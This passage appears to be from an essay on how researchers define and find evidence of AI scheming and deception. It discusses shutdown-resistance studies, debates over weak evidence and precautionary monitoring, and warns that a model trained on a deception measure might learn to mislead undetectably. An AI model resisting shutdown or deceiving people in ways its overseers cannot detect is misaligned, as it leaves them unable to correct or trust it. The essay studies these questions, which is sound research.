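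Shimi wrote more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Developers now have to decide whether to release systems that many people will use, and they can't wait for a settled theory of deception. But an exact definition won't help them much if nobody knows what would count as evidence. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that researchers have a definition of scheming, "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", but no agreed account of which experiments would show that a system meets it.

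In some studies, researchers tell a model to complete a task at all costs and also to shut itself down. If it sometimes carries on working, they report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. Gupta and colleagues cite a later investigation that traced much of the behaviour in one shutdown study to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Rewriting an ambiguous instruction can fix it, but would not remove a goal of self-preservation.

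Some people would answer that scheming could be catastrophic, so we should accept weak evidence of it while there is still time to act. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the stakes should not change how we assess the evidence, and that work without credibility harms the whole field, though they allow that publishing early is sometimes right. Both sides have a point, because justifying a precaution takes different evidence from justifying a belief. A developer who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is scheming can reasonably pay for extra monitoring without announcing that the model is scheming.

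Researchers can also keep using words like "deceive" while they wait for a definition. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends such words as useful for prediction. Someone who works out an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half much better. The study makes no claim about mental states and concedes that it is often hard to tell whether an agent did something intentionally. This predictive use of the words is enough for monitoring but not for assigning blame.

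Provisional definitions are riskier in training than in auditing. Auditors can replace a faulty definition before the next test, but a model trained on one may learn to exploit its faults. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure of deception called belief misalignment, which matches human judgments better than four earlier measures. This match is a good reason to use the measure in an audit but a weaker reason to train a model on it, because the model might learn to mislead people in ways that neither they nor the measure would detect.
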